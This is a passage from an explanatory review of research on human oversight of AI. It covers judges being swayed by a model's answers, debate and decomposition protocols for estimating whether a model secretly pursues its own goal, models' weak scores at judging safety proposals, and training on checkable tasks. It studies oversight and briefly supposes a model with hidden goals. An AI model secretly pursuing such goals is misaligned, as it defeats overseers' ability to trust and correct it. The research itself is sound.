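Their second study gave 106 people about 20 minutes of online research per question, and people became more confident in the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Ten more participants did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right about as often as the others (73%). With such a small group, this is only a hint that the model's answer gave people little they could not have found themselves.

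A protocol can reduce this bias by hiding the model's preferred answer until the judge has decided. That works for a citation, where a reader can write down what the source reports before seeing the claim. It works less well for a question such as whether a model is safe, because the judge can guess the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing protocols with judges who start out biased.

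### Questions that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols may not be enough for research into AI safety. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of this research, and people use the results to estimate the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A protocol can divide this estimate into smaller questions, but some of those will also need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real one. Experts may disagree about this even after reading all the evidence, and no quotation from it will settle the disagreement. Dividing the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has measured how often they are.

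Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least 5%. A debate about any one paper would not reveal this shared weakness, since each paper could be sound given its assumptions.

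Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking one agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it established, and another to test the replacement by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. People could then read the new studies carefully and would have fewer connections between studies to work out. However, the new studies could still share an assumption with the research they replace.

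Models have so far judged research ideas poorly. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

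The test has no easy check for which proposal was better, because the experts' labels are opinions and finding out would mean carrying out both proposals. If Elasky and colleagues are right about when critics help, a model that is worse than people at judging proposals will be of little use to them as a critic on this task.

### Training on tasks that people can check

A developer could avoid judging such work directly by training a model on related tasks that are easier to check and relying on *generalization*, the transfer of what it learns to other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, which is hard to grade. Predicting the results of existing honesty tests is easy to grade, and a model that learns to predict them may also learn what makes models honest.

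It may also learn only how models behave on those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, better predictions will not lead to better experiments. Somebody also has to judge the experiments to find out whether the skill has transferred, which is the task the developer was trying to avoid. Some AI companies' leaders expect training on a growing range of checkable tasks to improve performance on tasks that are not checkable. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the usual evidence for this, such as models' skill at writing, comes from tasks that people can judge quite reliably.

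Researchers can study transfer on tasks where a laborious check exists but is left out of training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. For the first kind, a developer could reward a model for accurate citations to short abstracts, which are quick to check, and then have specialists read a sample of its citations to long papers. The result would show whether careful citing carries over to the long papers, provided the specialists notice the errors.
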